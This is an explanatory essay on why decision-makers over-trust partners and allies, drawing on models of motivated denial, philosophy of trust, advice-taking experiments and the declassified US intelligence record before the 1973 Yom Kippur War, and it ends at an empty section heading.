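| Situation | Loss if she does nothing | Amount she can avert | Cost of facing the facts | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's denial has no effect on her | 100 | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Partner's denial helps her | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Partner's denial harms her | 200 | 40 | 240 | 200 |
| Partner's denial harms her, but she can leave | 200 | 150 | 75 | 200 |

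The decision-maker would accept her evidence of danger if she were on her own. When her partner's denial doubles the loss, she does better to deny the danger too, even though her evidence is just as strong and she has more at stake.

In the full model, the same group can settle into either realism or denial. Let p be the chance of bad news, H and L the value of each person's effort after good and bad news, and d the share of each person's payoff that depends on the others. If L is negative, so that effort does harm after bad news, both habits can sustain themselves when

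p × (H − L) < d × (−L)

provided that people give anticipation a weight within a middle range. Suppose, for example, that p is 0.1, H is 1, L is −1 and d is 0.5. The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.5, so the condition holds. If effort costs 0.3, and we ignore discounting and any cost of suppressing the news, the group faces the facts when an anticipated payoff matters less than 0.62 times as much as a real one. Above 0.80 it denies them. Between those weights, either habit will last once everyone has adopted it. Someone whose payoff depended only on her own effort would fully face the facts at any weight up to 1.3.

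The left side of the condition shrinks as bad news becomes rarer, so rare disasters, such as surprise attacks and bank failures, are especially likely to leave a group with both possibilities. Worse news makes a wrong decision more harmful, which encourages realism, but it also increases the damage that others do by persisting. Bénabou finds that worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied.

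### Someone who cannot leave the partnership

As the last row of the table shows, a decision-maker who can leave can escape most of the harm, so she benefits from seeing the danger. But a bank supervisor can't swap a troubled bank for a healthier one, and a government may have no other ally in the region. Bénabou finds that collective denial becomes more likely as people's fates depend more on one another and they have fewer ways out.

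He extends the model to unequal relationships, where beliefs tend to pass from the people whose decisions matter most to the people those decisions affect. His main case is a hierarchy in which subordinates pick up their leaders' realism or denial. By the same logic, a minister with the final say could adopt her ally's beliefs if the ally's conduct affects her much more than hers affects the ally.

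Under Bénabou's account of denial, a supervisor's beliefs about a danger would depend on what she can do about it as well as on her evidence for it. Suppose she gains the power to close a failing bank safely but learns nothing new about the bank. Her denial should weaken, because she can now avert more of the loss. A Bayesian supervisor might start investigating more closely, since what she learns is now more useful, but her estimate of the danger shouldn't rise merely because she has a remedy. Researchers could therefore look for officials who became alarmed soon after gaining a new power and before they learned anything new.

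The model has important limits as an account of over-trust. Bénabou gave everyone the same information so that nobody would have a reason to learn from anyone else's behaviour. This distinguishes the contagion from ordinary herding, in which people follow others who may know something they don't, but it leaves out the decision-maker who has seen a report her partner hasn't. The model also assumes that people dread the loss personally, which may not be true of an official who expects to have left the job before it happens. Bénabou supports the theory with official inquiries and histories of financial crises, but he acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

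### Trust and the questions people stop asking

A decision-maker can also fail to question a partner without dreading anything, because she trusts it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. If a colleague walks past your door at the same time every day, you may rely on him to tell the time, but you have no right to feel betrayed when he stays at home. Trusting him, in Baier's sense, means depending on his goodwill and accepting that he could harm you. She also warned that examining the basis of trust can damage it even when it was well founded, which gives both sides a reason not to examine it.

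Karen Jones, in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. She compared its effect to blinkers, because someone who trusts a friend doesn't consider some interpretations of what the friend does. This makes trust resistant to contrary evidence in a way that a favourable prior belief isn't. Someone with a favourable prior gives the bad interpretation a low probability and raises it as evidence accumulates, but someone who trusts may never consider that interpretation, in which case the evidence doesn't raise its probability.

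In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that needn't involve any view of the other party's goodwill. People who trust the ground walk on it while thinking about something else. A nervous climber relies on her rope but doesn't trust it, because she keeps wondering whether it will hold. In Nguyen's account, to trust something is to be disposed to accept that it will do its job and to deflect questions about whether to accept that. People need this kind of trust because they don't have enough attention to examine everything they depend on. After a head-on car crash, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill, but couldn't stop being suspicious of them.

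Someone can trust this way and still be sceptical in general. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how often people misremember but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. Similarly, an intelligence agency could review an ally's record every year, list its weaknesses, and still accept each week's estimate without question. The annual review would be poor evidence that anyone had examined a particular estimate that later proved wrong.

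A rational decision-maker also leaves many estimates unchecked, as the model of checking effort showed, but she starts checking again as soon as a contrary report makes it worthwhile. Someone who trusts in Nguyen's sense can keep trusting despite some evidence that would count against the partner if she thought about it. Historians can compare what officials asked the partner before and after a contrary report arrived. Officials who asked new questions and still accepted the estimate may have weighed the evidence sensibly. If they asked nothing after a strong report, Nguyen's account explains their conduct better.

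### Whether friendship demands partial belief

Some philosophers think that good friends should believe better of each other than the evidence warrants. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Simon Keller imagines a man waiting to hear a friend read her poems at a café where the poetry is usually poor. He has no evidence that hers will be better. Keller argues that a good friend would still be inclined to expect her poems to be good, so friendship can conflict with the ordinary standards for belief.

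In *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), Sarah Stroud argues that good friends respond to damaging stories about each other by looking harder for holes, thinking of more innocent explanations and reaching milder conclusions than a stranger would. They can do this without ignoring any facts. Each extra question may be reasonable, but they ask such questions only about unwelcome stories. Kunda described people treating evidence they dislike in much the same way, but Stroud considers it part of being a good friend.

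One reply is that friends have more evidence about each other. Someone who has known a man for twenty years has good reason, from experience rather than loyalty, to doubt a report that he was cruel. In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013), Jason Kawall denies that friendship requires biased beliefs and argues that any slight bias it permits stays within what ordinary standards allow. Keller's listener can attend, hope for the best and applaud without predicting that the poems will be good. People may also want friends who see them accurately and still like them.

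Shared history is a serious difficulty for Stroud's examples, because loyalty and experience can both lead someone to think well of a friend. Their effects can be told apart if the friendship ends for reasons unrelated to the friend's honesty. If someone then starts to believe old stories about the friend that she used to dismiss, she was probably biased when she dismissed them. The equivalent for two governments would be officials starting to doubt an ally's military estimates after a trade dispute, although the ally's record on military matters had not changed.

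### From friends to institutions

These accounts describe individuals, and some apply better than others to a ministry or a regulator. Nguyen notes that even philosophers who think people can trust only agents count nations and corporations as agents, so people can at least trust an institution. It is harder to say whether an institution can itself trust somebody, because it has no feelings of optimism, although the staff who deal with the partner may have them.

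Nguyen's account is the easiest to apply to institutions, because an institution can have something close to an unquestioning disposition. Its forms may have space only for the partner's valuation, and its procedures may require a special reason to reopen that figure. These forms and procedures can outlast the officials who designed them, and their successors may accept the partner's figure without ever having formed a view of the partner's goodwill.

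The argument from friendship applies least well to bank supervisors. If friends may be partial towards each other, it is because their friendship is valuable to them and they accept its risks. A supervisor acts for depositors, who haven't agreed to bear the risks of her loyalty to a bank. So even if Keller and Stroud are right about friends, they haven't shown that a supervisor may believe a bank beyond the evidence, though her friendships with its staff could still tempt her to do so.

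### Capture without bribery

In James Kwak's account of cultural capture, the three sources of influence are identity, status and relationships. Each can sway an honest regulator, but each can also provide real information.

Identity can lead a supervisor who thinks of herself as a sophisticated financial professional to agree with others like her. Part of this could be sensible, since she can better judge arguments made in terms she knows. To separate the two explanations, one could give comparable supervisors the same analysis under the name of either an analyst from their own profession or an outside analyst with an equally good record. A Bayesian would give both versions the same weight.

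Deferring to status can also be rational, because people sometimes gain prestige and high pay by being good at their work. But skill at trading bonds is weak evidence that someone can predict whether poor households will keep up their mortgage payments. If a regulator gives a famous banker's opinion on household budgets more weight than that of a debt counsellor with a better forecasting record, the banker's expertise doesn't explain the regulator's choice.

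Relationships influence people because they want the good opinion of those they see often and dislike disagreeing with them. Financial regulators may see bankers every week but hardly ever see bank customers. An examiner who knows a bank's staff may also have learned things that aren't in the file, such as which manager's forecasts tend to be careful. So if a newly assigned examiner judges the same papers more harshly, that doesn't show that the previous one was captured by the bank. How accurate their estimates turn out to be is better evidence. If the familiar examiner is persistently too lenient and the newcomer's estimates are closer to the truth, familiarity has probably harmed the first examiner's judgement more than the extra knowledge has helped it.

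### The cost of challenging a partner

A partner can also discourage questions by cooperating less with those who ask them. Supervisors depend on a bank's staff to explain its systems, and a government that openly doubts an ally's intelligence may receive less of it. Suppose that a challenge has a 10% chance of exposing an error, that correcting the error would be worth 50, and that the decision-maker would lose cooperation worth 8 by making the challenge. The expected benefit is 5, which is less than the loss, so the decision-maker does better to keep quiet.

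A supervisor who keeps quiet about an estimate she still thinks is wrong has not over-trusted anyone, but her silence can change what she believes. According to Kunda's review, people who freely do something with foreseeable bad consequences often change their attitudes afterwards to avoid concluding that they were fools. A supervisor who let a doubtful valuation pass might therefore come to think it was good, and she could again cite the bank's expertise as her reason.

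Her silence can also mislead others. If she never records her doubts, her successor will find a file in which the bank gave its figure year after year and no supervisor objected. The successor may reasonably take this as agreement among several independent judges and defer to it, even though no such agreement existed.

Bénabou's model suggests that organisations should protect dissenters before trouble arises, because once bad news arrives everyone may prefer not to hear it. Asking officials for confidential estimates before they see the partner's figure would provide some of this protection. It would also help show whether they believe the partner or merely avoid challenging it. An official who privately disagrees but stays silent in meetings is avoiding the consequences of a challenge. If her confidential estimate moves towards the partner's only after she has failed to challenge it, and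 without new evidence, she has probably persuaded herself that the partner is right.

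## Laboratory experiments on advice, trust and motivated belief

Asking people for an estimate before they see anyone else's is also the standard way to study advice in the laboratory. In a judge–advisor experiment, a participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's figure and may revise her own. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that she moves:

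weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is 0 for a participant who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it fully. In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), someone starts with an estimate of 150, hears advice of 163 and settles on 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.38.

### How people use a stranger's advice

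In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies measuring how much weight people give to advice, and found that people favoured their own opinions over their advisers'. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the average weight on advice in this and several other well-known studies commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3.

The largest published review, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), found a somewhat higher average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42) across 129 independent samples with 17,296 participants. Results varied far more than that interval suggests. The reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, so weights of 0.25 and 0.55 are both unremarkable. There are signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

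Researchers usually compare these weights with 0.5, the best weight when two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. By that standard people take too little advice, since their average weight is 0.39. But under those conditions, a weight of 0.39 makes the typical error only about 2% larger than it would be at 0.5. The loss in accuracy is much greater when the adviser is the better judge.

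The mean weight given to advice also doesn't show how many people combine it with their own estimate. If 39% of participants adopted the advice and the rest ignored it, the mean weight would still be 0.39, but nobody would benefit from combining two equally good estimates. In their conference talk *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined over 100,000 observations from 49 studies to see how often this happens. Compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people more often declined the advice. Outright adoption, the complete deference that features in so many case histories, was fairly rare in the laboratory.

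### Keeping to one's own signal

Economists have found a similar reluctance in social-learning games. Each participant draws a private signal, such as a coloured ball from an urn, that hints at which of two states is true. She also sees earlier participants' guesses, and earns money if she guesses correctly. Sometimes the earlier guesses are strong enough evidence that she should guess against her own signal.

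Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of these experiments. He found that the average player contradicted her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so. When following others would have earned them more, most players failed to do so.

Part of this result came from how Weizsäcker measured the payoffs. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, noted that he had estimated the signals' reliability from the draws that happened to occur. They used the true reliability instead, in a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and that players earned 87% of what the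 best choice would have earned. The average player still needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before contradicting her own signal. When her own signal was the better guide, she followed it 92% of the time.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) builds on this idea and treats further advice as a way to reduce that imbalance. If this explanation is right, the tendency to discount advice may not protect a decision-maker from relying too much on a long-standing partner's estimates. A participant in a judge–advisor study typically sees only a number from someone she will never meet, whereas a bank's staff can spend an afternoon explaining how they reached their estimate.

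People may also think that others use evidence poorly. In one experiment in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), participants wrongly believed that other people's guesses responded only weakly to those people's private signals. Someone who believes this will underestimate how much information a guess contains. In *The Wisdom Of Others*, the economist Hanson proposes a social motive for not copying other people, which is that it makes you look unsure of your own information and ability. An official may face the opposite incentive if her superiors think highly of the partner, because disagreeing would then look riskier.

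Some of the discounting may be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants in judge–advisor experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that trusting too much can be very harmful outside the laboratory. Participants may bring a useful habit of caution into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them. Another chapter, *Context of advice*, adds that researchers often can't tell how much weight participants should have given the advice. For example, the formula for combining two unbiased, independent estimates gives a weight of 0.39 to an adviser whose errors are about 25% larger than the participant's own.

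*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that advice had less influence the further it was from the person's first opinion. An official with good intelligence of her own should therefore be especially hard to persuade when an ally flatly disagrees with it, which makes the case histories harder to explain.

### When better-informed people follow the crowd

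March and Ziegelmeyer designed an experiment to test whether people with good private information can follow others too much. They ran nine sessions in Munich, each with 15 participants. Seven participants each drew a ball from a virtual urn in which 14 of the 21 balls had the colour of the true state. They then guessed the state, and the experimenters revealed their guesses one at a time. The other eight saw these guesses and also drew a ball of their own. Nobody saw this second group's guesses, so its members had no reason to worry about influencing anyone. In one part of the session, they drew from a much more informative urn, in which 18 of the 21 balls had the right colour.

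The good signal favours one state by 18 to 3, or 6 to 1, while each weaker signal favours a state by 2 to 1. Four independent weaker signals would outweigh the good one, with combined odds of 16 to 1, but the public guesses weren't independent because later players partly copied earlier ones. March and Ziegelmeyer estimate that even a long run of identical guesses conveyed no more information than two weaker signals, or odds of 4 to 1. A participant with the good signal should therefore always have trusted it.

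Once contrary guesses outnumbered supporting ones by four or more, the average participant with a good signal abandoned it and followed the majority. Participants with good signals would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guesses. But when the same people drew from a poor urn, with only 12 correct balls out of 21, they gave their own signal too much weight. They seem to have responded too little to the difference between good and bad information.

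March and Ziegelmeyer ran three follow-up experiments to find the cause. Double counting can't be the whole explanation, because people still abandoned good signals too readily when they saw the other players' signals directly and so didn't have to allow for copying. They did so even more when the guesses came from computers they knew were following the best strategy. The researchers classed 44% of participants as conformists in that experiment, compared with 34% when the guesses came from other people. Doubts about other people's competence apparently made participants somewhat less likely to follow them, and an official dealing with a highly respected partner has fewer such doubts.

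March and Ziegelmeyer's working paper shows that privileged information doesn't prevent over-trust, even when people know exactly how good their information is. However, its participants were anonymous students earning one euro for a correct guess, and they were responding to a majority of strangers rather than a single ally. March and Ziegelmeyer also describe a 2015 experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Weizsäcker, in which participants didn't account for the redundancy in others' actions. There too, the average participant would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

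In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested double counting more directly. Participants estimated an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. In one condition, they saw the first signal and then reports that each averaged it with a new signal. Suppose the first signal is 12 and three reports all say 8. Each new signal must have been 4, so the best estimate is the average of the four signals, which is 6. Someone who averages the figures on the screen gets 9, because the first signal is counted four times.

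Many participants made this mistake, though others avoided it entirely. Most could do the arithmetic, and their estimates improved greatly when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying signals. This suggests that a government receiving the same ally's view through several channels could, with little effort, guard against the mistake by listing the original sources before counting the reports. Doing so would help less if the reports shared an assumption that nobody had written down.

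### Advice from people with something to gain

In most judge–advisor experiments, the advisor gains nothing by misleading the judge. In sender–receiver games, the sender can gain by misleading the receiver, so these games can test Crawford and Sobel's theory of strategic communication. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), an early version of a 2006 article, reports an experiment in which a sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender then sent a message to a receiver, who chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver exceeded it by an amount both players knew.

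As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the two players' interests moved apart. But when the sender wanted a number that was 4 above the truth, messages still contained information and receivers relied on them, although the theory predicts that messages would convey nothing and receivers would ignore them. This pattern didn't fade over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it again with participants in Taiwan, and *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that it persists when senders write in their own words.

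Receivers were partly right to listen, because senders were more honest than the theory predicts. When the sender's message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25, compared with an average of 5 across all rounds. Over-trust begins when a receiver takes the message at face value. Based on the frequencies Cai and Wang report, a receiver who heard "5" and chose 5 could expect about 70 points, while one who allowed for the exaggeration and chose 3 could expect about 80. Some receivers always believed the sender. Lafky, Lai and Lim divide the explanations for over-communication into those based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, and those based on limited strategic thinking. A receiver who knows that many people dislike lying isn't naive to give a message some weight.

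*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports an experiment on how people interpret silence. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and earned more if the receiver guessed high. Receivers as sceptical as Milgrom and Roberts recommend would have assumed that silence meant the number was 1. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. This excessive trust was clearest when participants didn't get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. Bank supervisors may likewise never learn what a bank left out.

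Telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. The table gives rounded averages for three versions of the experiment.

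| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate by the participant | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or because they expected participants to mark their figures down. Participants did mark them down, but not by enough. Between the first version and the last, the advice rose by about $8 and participants' final estimates rose by about $4. Participants in the last version still gave too much weight to an adviser they knew was exaggerating, even though their estimates were far enough below the advice to look properly sceptical.

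People may also follow advice they distrust, which is not over-trust. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

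### Experiments closer to a partnership

Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002) adapted a trust game to auditing. Students played either managers, who could send nonbinding reassurances, or auditors, who had to decide how much to trust the managers. Auditors acting alone tended to trust them too much. King found that this bias disappeared among auditors who belonged to a group with its own norms and some social pressure to follow them. Loyalty to colleagues can protect an auditor from the client's influence, although a group whose norm was to get along with clients would presumably have the opposite effect.

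In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) tested whether people believe the slanted judgements they give on behalf of someone else. They associated participants with one side of a possible company sale, then asked them to estimate the company's value. Participants' public estimates favoured their side, and so did private estimates for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. This suggests that they believed their public estimates rather than knowingly misreporting. The study can't show how ten years with the same client would affect a professional such as an auditor. Experimenters can rarely change who pays real auditors, although economists did so in the Indian state of Gujarat.

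A bargaining experiment shows that such a bias can begin while people read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of participants the same file about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each privately predicted what a judge would award. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

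All the participants had the same evidence and a reward for predicting accurately, so private information can't explain the gap. The effect of the timing fits Kunda's account, in which people search the evidence in a way guided by what they wish were true. An examiner who reads a bank's file after months of working with its management might likewise draw different conclusions from it than she would have on her first day. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were adversaries who wanted money from each other, and nobody was advising them.

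*Trust is a two way street* reports that advisers are more persuasive when they show that they trust the decision-maker, although this trust usually has nothing to do with how accurate their advice is. An ally that shares its secrets may therefore gain influence both from the information itself and from the trust that sharing it shows.

Unlike these experiments, *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Jan Engelmann, Maël Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tests whether dread alone can distort what people see. Participants identified visual patterns, knowing that some might be followed by an electric shock. They were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous, and higher rewards for accuracy didn't significantly help. This is good causal evidence for one part of Bénabou's theory, that people avoid unwelcome conclusions when the wait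 for a bad outcome is unpleasant. There was no partner to offer reassurance, so the experiment can't show whether a respected ally makes denial easier. A natural next step would be to give participants a private warning of a shock and then have a second person tell them not to worry.

### Advice from computers

People don't generally give less weight to advice because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants who had already made their own estimates moved further towards the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Another team, presenting in the same conference session as Helmer and colleagues, also reported a preference for algorithmic advice, including advice that combined human and algorithmic estimates.

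Radiologists provide a closer parallel to a decision-maker with privileged information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed professional radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. The predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, but they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading when the two had much in common, so they counted some of the same evidence twice.

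### Why people can discount advice and still over-trust

People can over-trust advice even when they give it little weight, because over-trust depends on how much weight the advice deserved. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whom the experimenters had described as poor, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.48 to those described as good. The best weight can be anything from 0 to 1, so people who stay within this narrow range will give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much. The table compares these weights with the best weights for four hypothetical unbiased advisers.

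| Adviser | Best weight | Weight people typically give | Typical error at that weight, if ignoring the adviser gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as good, errors half as large, independent | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Described neutrally, errors equally large, independent | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Described as poor, errors three times as large, independent | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.18 |
| Described as good, but only adds noise to the decision-maker's own evidence and doubles its error | 0 | 0.48 | 1.30 |

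The last adviser resembles an ally with a good reputation that has read the same reports as the decision-maker. A participant who moved less than halfway towards this adviser's estimate would count as discounting advice under the usual benchmark of 0.5, yet her typical error would be 30% larger than if she had never asked. Laboratory findings and case histories therefore conflict partly because psychologists mostly chose to study advice worth taking, while historians chose occasions when the advice turned out not to be worth taking.

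People also give more weight to advice on uncertain questions. When participants knew nothing in particular about the adviser, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.35 for questions with one definite answer and 0.55 for matters of opinion or forecasts. Ministers and supervisors mostly face the second kind. An often-cited study by Francesca Gino and Moore (2007) similarly found that people take more advice on difficult tasks. Journals have since retracted four papers that Gino co-authored, after concerns about their data. None of the four was about advice, but her results deserve more caution than others until someone replicates them. They can't have distorted the overall average much, because even ten samples with weights 0.2 too high would have raised a simple average of all 129 by less than 0.02.

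A continuing relationship could either increase or reduce over-trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, so people who deal repeatedly with a bad partner should quickly lose trust in it. But people can only react to errors they discover. A participant who sees the right answer after every round soon learns whether her adviser gives good advice, while a government may wait a decade to find out whether an ally can recognise preparations for war. Meanwhile, the partner explains its reasoning, shares confidences and becomes awkward to contradict, which should make its estimates more persuasive but not necessarily more accurate.

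The order in which people receive information may also matter. In a judge–advisor experiment, participants must commit to an estimate before they see the advice, which gives them an opinion to defend. Officials often receive a partner's interpretation along with the raw reports, or before them. The evidence is mixed on whether hearing advice first makes people more deferential. Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2015) found in *Pushing Away from Representative Advice* that people who saw advice before forming an opinion ended up close to it less often than people who made their own estimate first. Their participants had general knowledge to draw on and no loyalty to the adviser. Recording a first estimate is still useful, because without one nobody can measure how far the partner moved the decision-maker.

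The experiments give little support to the idea that officials would be more careful because they have so much to lose, though laboratory stakes are tiny compared with a war or a bank failure. After allowing for how good the adviser seemed and how uncertain the question was, Bailey and colleagues found that payment for accuracy had no separate effect on how much weight people gave to advice. In the shock experiments, higher rewards didn't significantly reduce wishful thinking, and the participants most likely to misread a pattern were the ones with something to fear from it.

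## The declassified record of Washington's reliance on allied intelligence

The American officials who misjudged the Middle East in 1973 had far more at stake than any laboratory participant, and they had months of warning. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 24 October 1972, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told his top commanders that he intended to fight, according to the Department of Defense's history. He wanted to seize a strip of land along the Suez Canal, under the protection of Soviet-supplied anti-aircraft missiles. This would put him in a position to negotiate an Israeli withdrawal from the Sinai, which he didn't expect to reconquer by force.

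### What Washington knew by the end of September

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and from September 1973 also his secretary of state, learned of Egypt's frustration directly in secret meetings that year with Hafez Ismail, Sadat's security adviser. Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, an annotated collection of American records, describes one on 20 May at which Ismail presented war as the alternative to accepting the status quo. Kissinger replied that military action would make the situation worse. One of Ismail's staff later recalled a harsher message, that Egypt shouldn't expect to win at the negotiating table what it had lost on the battlefield, but the American record of the meeting contains nothing like it.

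American agencies had noticed Arab governments moving missiles and bombers and putting their air forces on higher alert. In a paper from early May, now among the CIA (1973) records, officials judged that these moves might be preparations for war but were also meant to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. The officials saw no "rational basis for an attack at an early date".

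Other analysts came closer to understanding Sadat's reasoning. That spring, some of the CIA's Egyptian sources thought it naive to suppose he was bluffing. In a formal estimate in May, quoted in the CIA's historical essays, analysts wrote that if diplomacy failed again, the temptation to use force to make Washington act "might prove irresistible". They added that if Egypt did attack, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences".

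The State Department's intelligence bureau went furthest, forecasting on 31 May that war by autumn was a better than even bet. Roger Merrick, its desk officer for Egypt, expected Sadat to fight in order to draw in the great powers, and warned of prolonged oil embargoes. He later explained that Egyptian forces were already in place and had raised no significant alarm. According to the National Security Archive, the department's Near East office rejected the forecast, and Kissinger tried to get the two offices to reconcile their views, but they were still arguing when the war began.

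In June, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late in California to warn them that war might break out unless the superpowers encouraged negotiations. Cohen and Davis, in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, add that Kissinger had heard a similar warning near Moscow in May. But Burr reports that the Soviets didn't learn of Sadat's decision until October, and Brezhnev was also asking the Americans to endorse principles that included an Israeli withdrawal. Kissinger took the warning as a negotiating tactic, noting that it was "typical of Soviets to spring on us at last moment".

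By September the warnings had become specific. The CIA circulated reports from its sources to a small group of officials. One from mid-September described Syrian movements towards the Golan Heights as preparations for war disguised as training, and mentioned a joint operation with Egypt under the same disguise. Another, dated 29 September, set out a plan for at least four Syrian divisions to attack along an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders. The sources didn't all agree, and one Syrian officer described the build-up as defensive.

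The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also had independent data. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues from partly declassified internal histories that the agency had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. Its specialists had noticed changes in how Egyptian forces protected their communications. They were sending out about 200 reports a week on Egyptian and Syrian preparations, more than most analysts had time to read. But nearly all the original reports remain classified, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was before the war.

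### A week of reassurance

On Sunday 30 September, Kissinger met the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, and asked what he made of the situation. Dinitz assured him that there was "no possibility of an attack", as Kissinger told his staff three weeks later in a meeting that the INSS article describes. Kissinger was still uneasy and asked for American intelligence estimates. He received two, and both described an Arab attack as highly improbable.

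He also wanted to know whether the CIA believed its source on the Syrian plan. New Hampshire Public Radio's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting* (2013) reports that the question went to Richard Kovar, the agency's top Middle East analyst. Kovar and his colleagues replied that an attempt to retake the Golan Heights "has no hope of success" and would cripple the Syrian army, with profound consequences for President Hafez al-Assad, whom they considered cautious. "My hand didn't tremble," Kovar recalled. But his argument showed at most that the plan was foolish, and Syria might have adopted it anyway.

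Besides sending its attaché for the briefing that Ambassador Keating later recalled, the American embassy in Israel asked the Israelis on 5 October about unscheduled Soviet flights to Egypt and Syria. The Israelis knew of the flights but weren't sure of their purpose. They also didn't know whether a group of Sukhoi bombers had returned to an airfield near Damascus. Despite these gaps, they were confident that Egypt's deployment was defensive, and they gave a similar answer about Syria's.

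American estimates were similarly reassuring all week. On 3 October the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Syrian and Egyptian movements coincidental. The next day the board that coordinated the agencies' views judged that major hostilities remained "unlikely for the immediate future". By then the NSA had taken the unusual step of sending a young briefer to persuade CIA analysts that war was imminent, but they remained unconvinced. On 5 October the CIA conceded that Egypt's exercises might be larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but said they "do not appear to be preparations for a military offensive against Israel".

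By then the Israelis were becoming less sure. The Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* quotes an NSA account in which they were "waffling on their convictions" and had asked the Americans for guidance but received none. Late on 5 October, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, sent Washington a message in which she wondered whether Egypt and Syria feared an Israeli attack or planned one of their own. Kissinger was in New York and apparently didn't see it until the next morning, when Israel was already reporting that an attack was hours away. In a document published that day, the CIA still maintained that war made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Assad.

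### What the officials admitted

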